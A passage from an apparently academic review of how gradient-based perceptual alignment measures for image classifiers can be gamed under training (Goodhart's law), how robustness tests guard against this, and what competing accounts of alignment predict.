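A measure can describe classifiers well until someone trains a classifier to score highly on it. Training then favours whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be the property the measure was meant to capture. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

The cosine with a class representative shows how easy this can be. Ganz and colleagues rewarded each logit gradient for pointing along $m_k - x$, where $m_k$ is an image that represents class $k$. Add $h(x) = -\tfrac c2\|x\|_2^2$ to every logit. This changes no prediction, but for large $c$ every logit gradient points almost exactly along $-x$. If $x$ and $m_k$ are perpendicular and equally long, then

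$$\cos(-x,\; m_k - x) = \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2 \cdot \sqrt2\,\|x\|_2} = 0.71 .$$

A classifier could thus get a cosine of 0.71 for every class with gradients that contain no information about any of them. LPIPS would also be a risky training target, because, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* notes, distances of this type are open to attack. Training could therefore produce gradient maps that score better on LPIPS but look no better to people.

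The best protection is to test the trained classifier on something that the shortcut would not improve. Robustness is such a test for the cosine, because adding $h$ does not change any prediction. Training towards the references made the classifiers of Ganz and colleagues much more robust, so the training must have done more than exploit this shortcut. Their alignment term also helped classifiers that already had adversarial training. It raised accuracy under length-limited attacks from 60.8% to 61.7% with one standard method, and from 57.4% to 62.7% with another that had trained against max-norm attacks.

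Whether more aligned training makes a classifier more robust depends on the attack used to test it. For example, a vision transformer trained towards the nearest image of each class kept 13.9% accuracy under length-limited attacks but only 0.15% under max-norm attacks.

Fel and colleagues' neural harmonizer, which trains networks on ClickMe maps, also improved their match with Clicktionary, a separate collection of 200 human maps. This shows that the networks did not just memorise the ClickMe maps. But both collections record which locations people select, and both are compared with the same kind of gradient map, so this is agreement within a single method. The improvement in the timed recognition experiment is stronger evidence because it depends on answers rather than maps.

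Linsley and colleagues later found that harmonizing also affected robustness, although it involves no attacks. Fooling a harmonized ResNet-50 took an average change of length 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate. Having people name photographs altered along the harmonized network's gradient would test more than agreement with ClickMe maps, which don't show the direction in which to change an image.

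### What each account of alignment predicts

The results so far are compatible with several views of what the measures capture. Perceptual alignment could be one property that all of them measure with noise. They could measure several related properties, such as highlighting the right regions and pointing towards the right class. Or the scores could be by-products of smoothness and robustness, with no further property behind them. These views predict different outcomes:

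| | Classifiers matched for smoothness and robustness | Training strength with the best score | Standard classifier with blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | All measures still agree, as far as noise allows | The same for every measure | Improves on every measure or on none |
| Several properties | Measures agree in clusters | Differs between clusters | Improves on some clusters |
| By-products | Measures no longer agree | Depends on how each measure responds to smoothness and robustness | Catches up on measures that respond to smoothness |

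The simplest view is that the measures all capture one property, and the transfer from training targets to other tests gives it some support. The differing best weights that Chang Ortega and colleagues found are only weak evidence against it, because there were few training runs and the attribution maps were unusual. Low correlations between reliable measures, computed among robust classifiers only, would be much stronger evidence against it.

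Both Ahlert and colleagues and Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that human alignment in general has several dimensions. The definitions of the measures give another reason to expect this for gradients, because reversing a gradient's sign changes the signed cosine and the effect on altered photographs but not ClickMe scores or the tangent share. Almost any set of correlations could fit this view, so to test it, researchers have to predict in advance which measures belong together. For example, they could predict that measures that ignore the sign will agree more with each other than with those that use it.

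The by-product view explains why so many unrelated measures separate robust from standard classifiers. Its main difficulty is explaining why people who saw photographs altered towards a target animal often named that animal. Smooth noise would not make a dog look like a cat, and resisting small changes does not by itself specify what a cat looks like. A defender could reply that a standard classifier's gradient also contains this information, hidden under speckle, and that smoothing uncovers it. The pictures that Fort and Whitaker obtained from networks without robust training make this reply plausible. One could test it by repeating the experiment of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo with a standard classifier, blurring the gradient at every step and keeping the pixel budget at 30. If people then chose the target animal about 60% of the time, as they did with the robust classifier, robust training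 would not be necessary for the effect.
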